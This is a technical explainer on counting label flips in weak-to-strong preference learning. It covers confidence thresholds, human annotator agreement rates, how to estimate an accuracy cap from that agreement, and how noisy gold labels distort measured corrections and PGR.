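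A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should agree with the gold labels on 80 percent of the pairs where it gives its preferred response a probability of 0.8. Temperature scaling is a common way to improve calibration. Researchers divide every margin by a positive number T, which they choose to minimize log loss on a held-out set of pairs with gold labels. Each model needs its own T. The division never changes a margin's sign, so the flips stay the same and only their confidence changes.

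A student can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident when it contradicts its supervisor. The second student in the earlier example was right on 70 percent of all pairs. It was right on 81 percent of the pairs where it agreed with the supervisor, but on only 56 percent of its flips. If it gave every preference a probability of 0.7, it would be perfectly calibrated over the whole test set but much too confident on its flips. Researchers who use confidence to select flips should therefore check calibration on the flips themselves.

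### Counting only confident flips

A thresholded count includes a flip only if the student's confidence exceeds a threshold τ (tau). Otherwise, the weak label is kept. Confidence is the calibrated probability that the student assigns to the response it prefers, so it is never below 0.5. To be counted, a flip needs a calibrated margin above 0.85 when τ is 0.7, and above 2.20 when τ is 0.9.

For the first student, with its 150 flips and a supervisor that made 350 errors, suppose the counts are as follows:

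| τ | Corrections | Harmful flips | Flip precision | Share of flips counted | Correction rate | Net gain in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 66.7% | 100% | 28.6% | 50 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 15 | 80.0% | 50% | 17.1% | 45 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 3 | 89.3% | 18.7% | 7.1% | 22 |

Raising the threshold τ increases precision but reduces the net gain. Lowering τ from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 35 corrections and 12 harmful flips. Lowering it to 0.5 adds another 40 corrections and 35 harmful flips. Only 53 percent of these last flips are right, which lowers precision, but they still add five pairs to the net gain. Accepting more flips raises accuracy as long as more than half of the added flips are right.

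If the student is calibrated on its flips, any group of flips with confidence above 0.5 is right more than half the time, so a higher threshold can only lower the student's accuracy. A higher threshold makes sense if the student is overconfident or if harmful flips are especially damaging. If a harmful flip does three times as much damage as a correction does good, added flips have to be right more than 75 percent of the time to be worth accepting. Adding one for each correction and subtracting three for each harmful flip gives −50 at τ = 0.5, 15 at 0.7 and 16 at 0.9, so accepting every flip becomes the worst choice.

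Researchers should choose τ on different pairs from those they report results on. In this example, McNemar's z is 4.1 at τ = 0.5, 5.2 at τ = 0.7 and 4.2 at τ = 0.9. Someone who tried many thresholds on the test set and published the best result would overstate the evidence.

### Selecting weak labels by confidence

Confidence can also come from the supervisor, before the student trains. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) tested whether a strong model learns more from the weak labels that the supervisor assigns with the highest confidence.

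They followed the weak-to-strong set-up, with 30 percent of a set of human preference pairs for the small model and 70 percent for the larger one, but the larger model was an assistant trained with DPO and not a reward model. In one experiment, they kept only the pairs with the largest weak margins. In their main method, confidence-weighted preference optimization, they kept every pair and multiplied its loss by a confidence score:

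C = 2 × (σ(m) − 0.5)

Here m is the weak model's margin in favor of the response it prefers. C is 0 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the margin grows. A margin of 1.5 gives a weight of 0.64, while a pair that the weak model splits 0.51 to 0.49 gets 0.02. The method therefore gives near-ties almost no weight without needing a cutoff.

To evaluate the larger model, Afzali and colleagues had it write responses to new prompts. A separate reward model compared each response with one from the larger model before preference training. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the trained model's response won. The results below are averages over Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, its harmlessness pairs and the two combined. The OPT models have 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the Qwen models have 0.5 billion and 7 billion.

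| Labels used for training | OPT pair | Qwen pair |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% of weak labels | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| All weak labels | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Human labels | 65.7 | 60.4 |

Training on fewer, more confident labels gave better results for both pairs of models. Weighting the labels worked better still, averaging 72.3 across the two pairs against 68.5 for the most confident 30 percent. With the Qwen models, Afzali and colleagues also tried σ(m) as the weight, which gives a near-tie about half the weight of a very confident label. The average fell from 72.7 to 69.4, so reducing the influence of near-ties seems to matter.

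These scores rate the text the trained model writes. Afzali and colleagues do not count label flips, so we can't tell from the results how many weak labels the larger model corrected or made wrong. The weak models agreed with the human labels on 63 to 69 percent of pairs overall. Confident labels may help because they are more often right, or because the two responses in those pairs differ more and the larger model learns more from the contrast. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

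The comparison with human labels is also less secure than it looks in the table. Each result comes from a single training run. In another comparison in the same paper, human labels scored 71.5 with the larger OPT model and 71.1 with the larger Qwen model on the combined pairs, against 64.4 and 61.8 in the filtering experiment. Those differences are bigger than the average gains from filtering. In the other comparison, the weighted method scored below human labels with OPT (69.9) and above them with Qwen (75.2).

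Rescaling a probability to run from 0 to 1 doesn't calibrate it, although Afzali and colleagues call C "well-calibrated". In one pair they print, the weak model contradicted the human choice with a confidence of 0.9999. The user wants to avoid paying taxes, and the weak model preferred the response "You can download it from your browser." In another pair, with a confidence of 0.03, both responses are "You're welcome". The dataset still records a human preference, so without a tie rule, the weak model's choice would count as an error.

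Confidence also became less useful when the weak model labeled new responses that the larger model wrote during training. On the combined pairs, the weighted method scored 55.1 and the unweighted one 56.3, while a dedicated reward model in the same role scored 85.3. Afzali and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the new responses and those the weak model had trained on. A threshold chosen on one source of responses may need rechecking on another.

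### Learning how strong a preference is

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on hard labels has to infer the size of each margin from patterns across many pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds direct evidence of margin size, such as how quickly an annotator chose or how many annotators agreed.

Such evidence is hard to compare across people, since some annotators are always fast. ResponseRank therefore sorts comparisons into groups, for instance one per annotator, and ranks them within each group from strongest to weakest preference. It uses only the order. Training then makes the reward model's margins follow that order and stay above zero. For two comparisons, where m₁ is the margin for the stronger preference and m₂ for the weaker, the model maximizes:

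P(ranking) = e^(m₁) / (e^(m₁) + e^(m₂) + 1) × e^(m₂) / (e^(m₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator stands for a margin of zero. A model with m₁ = 2 and m₂ = 1 gives a probability of 0.49, and a model with those margins swapped gives 0.22, although both models pick the right winner in both comparisons. With only one comparison in a group, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair. When they measured preference strength by agreement among annotators, the reward model scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than with Bradley–Terry. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response time did not help. Agreement is expensive to measure, however, because several people must label the same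 pair. The method discards ties, which would be natural examples of very weak preferences.

They also propose the Pearson distance correlation as a measure of how well a model learns preference strength. It is the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the differences between responses, ignoring which response is ahead. Doubling a model's scores doesn't affect it, so it avoids part of the calibration problem. But it can only supplement a flip count, not replace one, because it requires true values, which researchers have only in synthetic data, and because a model can do well on it while getting the direction of many preferences wrong.

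### What to report with a flip count

A report of flips should give the rule for handling ties and the number of ties in the gold labels, the weak labels and the student's preferences. If the researchers dropped pairs, readers also need to know how many of them were flips.

A paper that uses a confidence threshold should define confidence, give the threshold, and explain how the researchers calibrated the margins and on which pairs. A threshold on raw margins has no clear meaning for another model.

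Reports should give precision together with coverage, the share of flips that pass the threshold. At τ = 0.9, only 28 of the first student's 150 flips pass. Of those, 89 percent are corrections, but they repair only 7 percent of the supervisor's errors. The most useful format is a table of corrections and harmful flips at several thresholds, including 0.5, so that readers can calculate the net gain and decide how heavily to weigh harmful flips.

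## How often human annotators agree on preferences

Counting flips means treating gold labels as correct, but most gold labels come from people, who don't always agree. The usual estimate is that two people choose the same response about 70 percent of the time, based on a few projects that measured agreement in different ways.

### Where the 70 percent comes from

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare short summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues later measured agreement on the wider range of requests used for InstructGPT. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowd workers choose between two replies at each turn of a conversation.

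| Project | Comparison | Ties | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with researchers | Excluded | Two summaries from the same small model | 77 ± 2% |
| | Researchers with one another | Excluded | Same | 73 ± 4% |
| | Labelers with one another | Excluded | Training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labelers with one another | Encouraged for similar responses | Rankings of several responses to a prompt | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
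| | Held-out labelers with one another | Encouraged for similar responses | Same | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowd workers | Weakest preferences dropped | About 320 test pairs | About 63% |

The 77 percent agreement partly reflects how OpenAI chose and trained its labelers. New labelers judged pairs that the researchers had already judged, sometimes saw the researchers' reasons, and stayed on the project only if they agreed with the researchers often enough. Anthropic chose its crowd workers for how well they wrote, and checked agreement only afterward. Bai and colleagues call their 63 percent agreement poor, but they suspect the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

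Screening doesn't fully explain how often annotators agree. Ouyang and colleagues picked their training labelers partly for agreement with the researchers' own rankings, but the held-out labelers, who took no screening test, agreed with one another more often than the training labelers did.

The Anthropic comparison also resembles a weak-to-strong experiment with crowd workers as the weak supervisor. The largest reward model, trained on the crowd workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. If we treat the researchers' labels as correct, the model's corrections slightly outnumbered its harmful flips, though with 320 pairs the difference could be due to chance.

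Agreement also depends on how similar the responses are. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement ranged from about 65 percent for their least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from one heavily trained model, to about 85 percent for their most proficient labelers on the easiest comparisons. A gold set of near-identical responses will therefore have less reliable labels than a set of clearly different ones.

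### The question and the rule for ties

People agree more when the question is narrower. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65 percent of the time when they gave one overall preference, 69.00 percent when asked only about helpfulness, and 66.53 percent when asked only about safety. Some of the disagreement over overall preferences probably comes from people weighing helpfulness and safety differently. The student annotators in *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 70 percent of helpfulness judgments and 86 percent of harmlessness judgments.

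Agreement also varies by kind of task. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, collected four human preferences per pair. Agreement between one annotator and the others averaged 67.0 percent and ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across 11 kinds of task.

How ties are scored can change the agreement rate as much as the task does. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction-trained models, reports agreement of 0.72 between two annotators. Its rule gives one point if they agree, half a point if only one calls a tie, and nothing otherwise. Suppose two annotators pick the same winner in 60 of 100 pairs and opposite winners in 16, and only one calls a tie in the other 24. This rule gives 72 percent agreement, while counting only exact matches gives 60 percent and dropping every pair with a tie gives 79 percent.

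### Correcting for chance

Two people who tossed coins would agree on half of all forced choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula that error consistency uses for models:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each annotator gives each answer. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs without ties and agree on 73. One prefers the first response 60 times and the other prefers it 53 times. The agreement expected by chance is 0.60 × 0.53 + 0.40 × 0.47, or 0.506. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.506) / 0.494, or 0.45, which means the annotators achieved a little less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

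When nearly all the answers are the same, raw agreement can be high even though kappa is low. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75 percent of judgments. Chance would have produced 97.77 percent agreement, so kappa was −0.010. These figures would fit 400 judgments in which one annotator marked three exceptions, the other marked six, and none of them matched. The annotators agreed about the ordinary cases, but the check gave no evidence that they could identify the exceptions.

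Agreement in preference datasets is often measured with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between two answers. On a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", opposite strong preferences are four steps apart, so the penalty is 16. Opposite slight preferences have a penalty of 4. A slight and a strong preference for the same response have a penalty of 1, although this would not count as a flip.

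*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, far above the other figures here. Annotators could not call a tie, which may have raised agreement, but the main reason is probably the cleaning described earlier, which removed outlying scores and the most disputed pairs. The dataset's developers credit this cleaning along with strict recruitment and quality control. Because the 0.890 was calculated on the labels that remained, it is little guide to how often two annotators agreed before the cleaning.

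### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

*Diverging Preferences* studied the individual labels in two datasets, with disagreements still included. In MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs, two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair and could call a tie. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the experts as having a graduate degree in the relevant field. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* inferred preferences from the differences in scores, so equal scores became ties.

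The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator called it a tie or had only a slight preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3–5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The 39 percent differs from the rate at which two people disagree, because one dissenter among four can be enough to make a pair diverge. If each annotator independently chose the more popular response 90 percent of the time, any two annotators would agree on 82 percent of pairs, but 34 percent of pairs would have at least one dissenter among the four.

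*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared labels within MultiPref's two groups and found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. That count treats a tie as a separate answer, so in many of these disagreements one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner.

### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* sorts the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories, based on the researchers' reading of samples of disputed pairs. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

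| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which reading of a vague prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
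| Safety | Whether the content is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task or say it can't be done | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, so sensible people could prefer either. The researchers conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity or underspecified prompts influence over 75 percent of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotation errors.

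The table doesn't give enough support for the second conclusion. The categories record the researchers' judgment of why annotators disagreed, and when three researchers independently labeled the same examples, their kappa was only 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The researchers also sampled only disputed pairs. Pairs on which everyone agrees may differ in length just as often, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement. A hurried annotator may also choose the longer response without reading it, and that careless choice would be counted under verbosity.

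### Reward models on disputed pairs

Whatever causes annotators to disagree, a useful reward model would give disputed pairs smaller margins than agreed ones. To test whether reward models do this, the researchers trained models with eight billion parameters and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Disputed and agreed pairs got similar margins, even when training used every annotator's label instead of only the majority's.

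They also tested whether a small margin could identify a disputed pair, using AUROC, which here is the chance that a random disputed pair has a smaller margin than a random agreed pair. The ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance. A confidence threshold on such a model's margins would therefore not remove disputed pairs from a flip count.

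As an alternative, the researchers trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response. Their mean-variance model predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The difference between two responses' scores follows a normal distribution. A difference within 0.5 of zero corresponds to a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 to a slight preference, and anything larger to a strong preference. The researchers trained the model to match the proportion of annotators who chose each label for a pair.

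Suppose response A's average score is 0.2 above B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 64 percent of annotators will call a tie and fewer than 1 percent will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20 percent will call a tie, while 26 percent will strongly prefer A and 20 percent will strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would represent both cases with the same small margin.

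For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a classifier that predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if scores of 1 and 5 are both likely.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
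| Mean-variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The mean-variance model detects disputes better than the ordinary models and is about as good at picking the preferred response. But its AUROC is only 0.615, so given one disputed and one agreed pair, it would pick the wrong one as disputed almost four times in ten.

### Error or real difference

Disagreement can mean that one response is better and some annotators missed it. *RE-PO* (2025), a method for training on noisy preferences, treats disagreement this way. It estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators is and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. It rated most of them reliable and gave low weights to a tail of annotators. Assistants trained this way did better on an automated benchmark than those trained with ordinary DPO. However, such a method could also rate an annotator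 with consistent but unusual tastes as unreliable.

Stiennon and colleagues provide further evidence that error causes disagreement. Agreement among their researchers rose to about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion can reveal a detail that someone missed, although it can also persuade people to give way. However, leaving out the labelers with poorer agreement did not improve their reward model, which is evidence against error as the explanation.

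Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 prompts with four responses, three of which the researchers had prepared to express different values. For instance, one response to someone struggling with a loss might offer religious comfort and another secular advice. In every country, participants differed widely in their average choices between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression.

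Each average rests on only a few choices, so chance accounts for some of that variation. The researchers also selected the responses to bring out differences in values. Zhang and colleagues found that the default answers of 21 language models to the same prompts in English almost always leaned toward secular and self-expressive values. Ordinary preference pairs therefore rarely offer a choice between different values, and conflicts of values may explain less of the disagreement about them.

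Jha compared expert and crowd worker labels in MultiPref. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. With only two people in each group, this could happen by chance. If all four annotators independently chose the better response 80 percent of the time and never called ties, groups that agreed internally would choose opposite winners on 11 percent of pairs. Across all of MultiPref, the rate ranged from 2.5 to 29.8 percent depending on how Jha resolved splits within a group. Six models ranked by win rate had the same order under either group's labels, because many individual differences cancel in an average. A flip count uses the individual labels, so these differences don't cancel.

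Whether a flip counts as a correction depends on why annotators disagree. Suppose three of four annotators prefer the short necklace answer, the weak label favors the long one, and the student reverses the label. If the long answer is worse, the student has fixed an error. If people just want different amounts of detail, the student has replaced a less common preference with a more common one, which is reasonable to call a correction only if the aim is to predict what most of a stated group prefers.

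If annotators' preferences often really differ, a better gold label may be the share of annotators who prefer each response, which *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses as its training target. For example, if 75% of annotators prefer the short answer, the target for that answer is 0.75. A student that moves from 0.40 to 0.70 gets closer to the target, while one that moves from 0.70 to 0.99 gets further from it without flipping the preference.

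### What repeated labeling can and cannot show

More annotators per pair give a better estimate of how opinion divides, but don't reveal why it divides. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. This could be because individual errors canceled out or because people's tastes differ. If everyone, researchers included, independently picked the right summary 83 percent of the time, two people would agree 72 percent of the time, and a majority of three would agree with a researcher 78 percent of the time, close to the observed result. The percentages would be the same if neither summary were right and each pair divided people 83 to 17 by taste.

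Asking the same people again can help show how much of the disagreement between annotators comes from unstable choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9 percent when the original preference was strong and 58.6 percent when it was slight. Participants matched their own earlier choices about as often as different people agree with each other in other studies, so unstable choices may account for much of the disagreement between people.

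The sample is small, and the task differs from those in the other studies. A better test would have several people judge the same pairs twice. If they repeated their own choices 90 percent of the time but agreed with one another 70 percent, much of the disagreement would reflect lasting differences between them. If both rates were near 70 percent, there would be little evidence of such differences.

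Neither kind of repetition reveals a mistake that most annotators share. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowd workers to do much fact-checking, and report that the workers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. Additional crowd workers would probably have confirmed those labels, and a reward model that reversed them would have been marked wrong.

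## What 70 percent agreement does to the count

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) found 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. So if two people choose the same response on 70 percent of pairs, a reward model may still be right more than 70 percent of the time. Boguslav and Cohen also looked for the origin of the idea that agreement is an upper limit on a system's score. They quote six papers that treat it as one, and none gives a source.

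The idea is wrong because disagreement between two annotators reflects both people's mistakes, while disagreement between a perfect model and one annotator reflects only the annotator's.

### Equal noise on every pair

Suppose every annotator picks the better response with probability p on every pair, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

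Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For 70 percent agreement, p is 0.816. A perfect model always picks the better response, so it matches one annotator's label about 82 percent of the time. This is the measurement cap, the highest score a perfect model could reach against imperfect gold labels. The equation has a second solution, 0.184, which the agreement rate alone can't rule out, because annotators who usually pick the worse response agree with one another just as often.

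*TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel planning, applies a version of this formula to real preferences. Three travel specialists judged each of 1,468 pairs of itineraries and could prefer either one or neither. They agreed 71.69 percent of the time, which implies that each was right 83.9 percent of the time. An automatic scorer matched the specialists on 60.29 percent of pairs, and the formula puts its true accuracy at an estimated 68.9 percent.

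*TripScore* compares the predicted rate at which all three specialists agree, 59.4 percent, with the observed rate, 59.0 percent. The close match only weakly supports equal noise. If the specialists always agreed on 43 percent of pairs and were each equally likely to choose either option on the rest, any two would agree just as often, and all three would agree 57.5 percent of the time.

### The range of possible caps

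Annotators find some pairs harder than others. For each pair, let p now be the share of annotators who would choose the first response, and let d = |2p − 1|. An even split gives d = 0 and a unanimous choice gives d = 1. For the moment, assume that the more popular response is the better one. On one pair, two annotators agree with probability (1 + d²) / 2, and a perfect model matches one annotator with probability (1 + d) / 2. Writing E for the average over all pairs:

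agreement = (1 + E[d²]) / 2

cap = (1 + E[d]) / 2

At 70 percent agreement, E[d²] is 0.4. Since d is never above 1, d² is never larger than d, so E[d] is at least 0.4 and the cap is at least 70 percent. The cap is exactly 70 percent if annotators are unanimous on 40 percent of pairs and choose at random on the other 60 percent. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so E[d] is at most √0.4, or 0.632, and the cap is at most 82 percent, the value found for equal noise. The agreement rate is therefore the lowest value the cap can take, although it is commonly assumed to be the highest.

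| Agreement | Lowest cap | Unanimous pairs at the lowest cap | Highest cap (equal noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 26% | 75.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 40% | 81.6% |
| 72.6% | 72.6% | 45.2% | 83.6% |

The first row uses Anthropic's comparison of researchers with crowd workers, treated here as one group, and the last uses the agreement among InstructGPT's training labelers.

The upper end follows from a result about nearest-neighbor classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar known example. With unlimited data, such a classifier acts like a second annotator, and Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that its error is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error any classifier could achieve. Devroye's *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981) gives two proofs. Replacing R with one minus the cap gives the limit in the last column.

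Real data probably fall between the extremes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are closer in quality. In one of its examples, with normally distributed quality, annotators label 77.8 percent of pairs correctly. Two such annotators would agree on 69.7 percent of pairs. If difficulty varies this smoothly in real data, 70 percent agreement means a cap of about 78 percent.

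The two formulas closely match the results of a simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022). Two simulated annotators assigned labels at random, with probabilities that depended on one number per item, and a simple classifier learned from 1,000 of their labels. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, compared with a predicted 0.17, and the classifier's kappa with them was about 0.35, as predicted. The classifier did better than the annotators because it consistently chose the likelier answer. In further simulations, it could fall below the annotators' agreement if it lacked information that they used, so a cap, which is the limit for a perfect model, doesn't predict how well a particular model will do.

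### Estimating the cap from several votes

When each pair has several votes, the average share of votes on the winning side overstates the cap, because each vote helps decide which side wins. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, collected five designers' votes on pairs of AI-generated designs. They report a "ceiling" of 0.741, described as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, but it is actually the average share of votes on the winning side. Five coin tosses per pair would give 0.69 by the same calculation.

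The published vote splits allow a better estimate. Five designers can be paired in ten ways. All ten pairings agree when the vote is 5–0, six agree when it is 4–1, and four agree when it is 3–2. Average agreement is therefore 57.6 percent, so accuracy against a new designer's label can be at most 69.5 percent. Scoring each designer against the majority of the other four, with half credit for a 2–2 tie, gives an accuracy of 60.2 percent. A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on these preferences reached 61.1 percent, well below the published ceiling but about level with an individual designer.

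The splits also help to place the cap within its range:

| | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 17.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% |
| Predicted by equal noise | 16.5% | 38.6% | 44.9% |
| Predicted by unanimous pairs and coin tosses | 20.5% | 26.5% | 53.0% |

The observed splits are closer to what equal noise would produce, so the cap is probably nearer 69.5 percent than 57.6 percent. Two votes per pair could not separate these cases because they would give only the agreement rate. Three votes could not separate them either when there are only two options, because the agreement rate then determines how many pairs split 3–0.

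*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that estimating the lowest possible error from vote shares understates it on average, and so overstates the cap. The bias shrinks quickly with more votes on clear-cut items but slowly on evenly split ones. Statistical corrections give different estimates when there are few votes. For texts labeled for emotion by about 3.4 people each, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) reports minimum error rates from 25.8 to 39.1 percent, depending on the estimator.

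### Flip counts with imperfect gold labels

A wrong gold label turns a correction into an apparent harmful flip, and a harmful flip into an apparent correction. Let ε (epsilon) be the probability that a gold label is wrong, and suppose for now that these errors are unrelated to either model's errors. The expected counts are:

measured C = (1 − ε) × C + ε × H

measured H = (1 − ε) × H + ε × C

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

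measured gain = (1 − 2ε) × true gain

If annotators are equally noisy and agree 70 percent of the time, a single annotator's label has an error rate of ε = 0.184, so the measured gain is 63 percent of the true one. The table shows the effect for the first student from the earlier 1,000-pair example and for a perfect student with the same supervisor.

| | First student, true | First student, measured | Perfect student, true | Perfect student, measured |
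|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 100 | 91 | 350 | 286 |
| Harmful flips | 50 | 59 | 0 | 64 |
| Errors kept | 250 | 314 | 0 | 119 |
| Correction rate | 28.6% | 22.4% | 100% | 70.5% |
| Flip precision | 66.7% | 60.5% | 100% | 81.6% |
| Accuracy gain | 5.0 points | 3.2 points | 35.0 points | 22.1 points |

The perfect student appears to make 64 harmful flips and leave 119 errors in place, but all of these cases are mistakes in the gold labels. Its correction rate reaches only about 70 percent, well below the 82 percent cap on accuracy, because many of the supervisor's apparent errors are correct answers where the gold label is wrong, and the perfect student keeps those answers.

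The total number of flips stays at 150 because it doesn't depend on the gold labels, but the net gain shrinks, so McNemar's z falls from 4.1 to 2.6. Getting back to 4.1 would take about two and a half times as many pairs. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (Foley, 2018) similarly concludes that researchers needed more labels at the existing level of agreement to tell competing methods apart on a dataset for detecting controversial topics.

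Researchers who know ε can reverse the calculation:

C = ((1 − ε) × measured C − ε × measured H) / (1 − 2ε)

This recovers 100 corrections from the measured 91 and 59, apart from rounding, but the result depends heavily on ε. If the gold labels had no errors, 91 and 59 would be the true counts.

### The effect on PGR

The same label noise changes every model's accuracy in the same way:

measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true accuracy

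In the example, the supervisor, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 65, 70 and 75 percent, and measured accuracies of about 59.5, 62.6 and 65.8 percent. The student's and ceiling's gains over the supervisor both shrink to 63 percent of their true size, so the PGR calculated from the expected accuracies is still 0.5.

The uncertainty in the PGR grows by a factor of about 1.6, because the expected gain falls from 50 pairs to 32 while the standard deviation of the student's gain stays at about 12 pairs.

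The cancellation requires the same error rate on every kind of pair. Suppose the student's net gain of 50 pairs comes from easy pairs, where 5 percent of gold labels are wrong, and the ceiling gains another 50 on hard pairs, where 40 percent are wrong. The measured gains are 45 and 10 pairs, so the measured PGR is 45 / 55, or 0.82, while the true PGR is 50 / 100, or 0.50. Uneven noise can also change the ranking of models. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that only uniform, symmetric noise guarantees, for any models and data, that the best model on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. In one experiment with asymmetric noise, the decision tree with the highest noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18 percent below the best available.

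These calculations cover errors in the test labels, with the trained models held fixed. Errors in the gold labels used to train the supervisor and the ceiling change the models, and that effect need not cancel out.

### Errors that annotators share

High agreement doesn't guarantee accurate labels. For example, annotators who always choose the longer response agree on every pair, but they are right only when the longer response is better. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that if one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, the annotators' average accuracy is at most roughly the square root of their agreement. For 70 percent agreement, that limit is about 84 percent, but their accuracy could be much lower.

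A second theorem in the same paper shows that a model's accuracy against human labels is a lower limit on its true accuracy if the model does well enough on the items people get wrong. With two responses to choose from, it must pick the better one on at least half of the mislabeled pairs. A weak supervisor trained on the same annotators' labels can fail to meet this condition, because it may have learned their mistakes.

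Mistakes shared by the gold labels and the supervisor can reverse the result of a flip count. In a variation on the first student's example, the overall gold error rate is still 18.4 percent, but the gold label is wrong on 40 percent of the pairs that the supervisor gets wrong and only 6.7 percent of those that it gets right. If these errors fall equally on flipped and unflipped pairs, 40 of the student's 100 corrections count as harmful flips, and about three of its 50 harmful flips count as corrections. Researchers would record 63 corrections and 87 harmful flips. The student is five points more accurate than its supervisor but would appear 2.3 points less accurate. The supervisor's accuracy would appear to be 74.6 percent, almost ten points above its true value.

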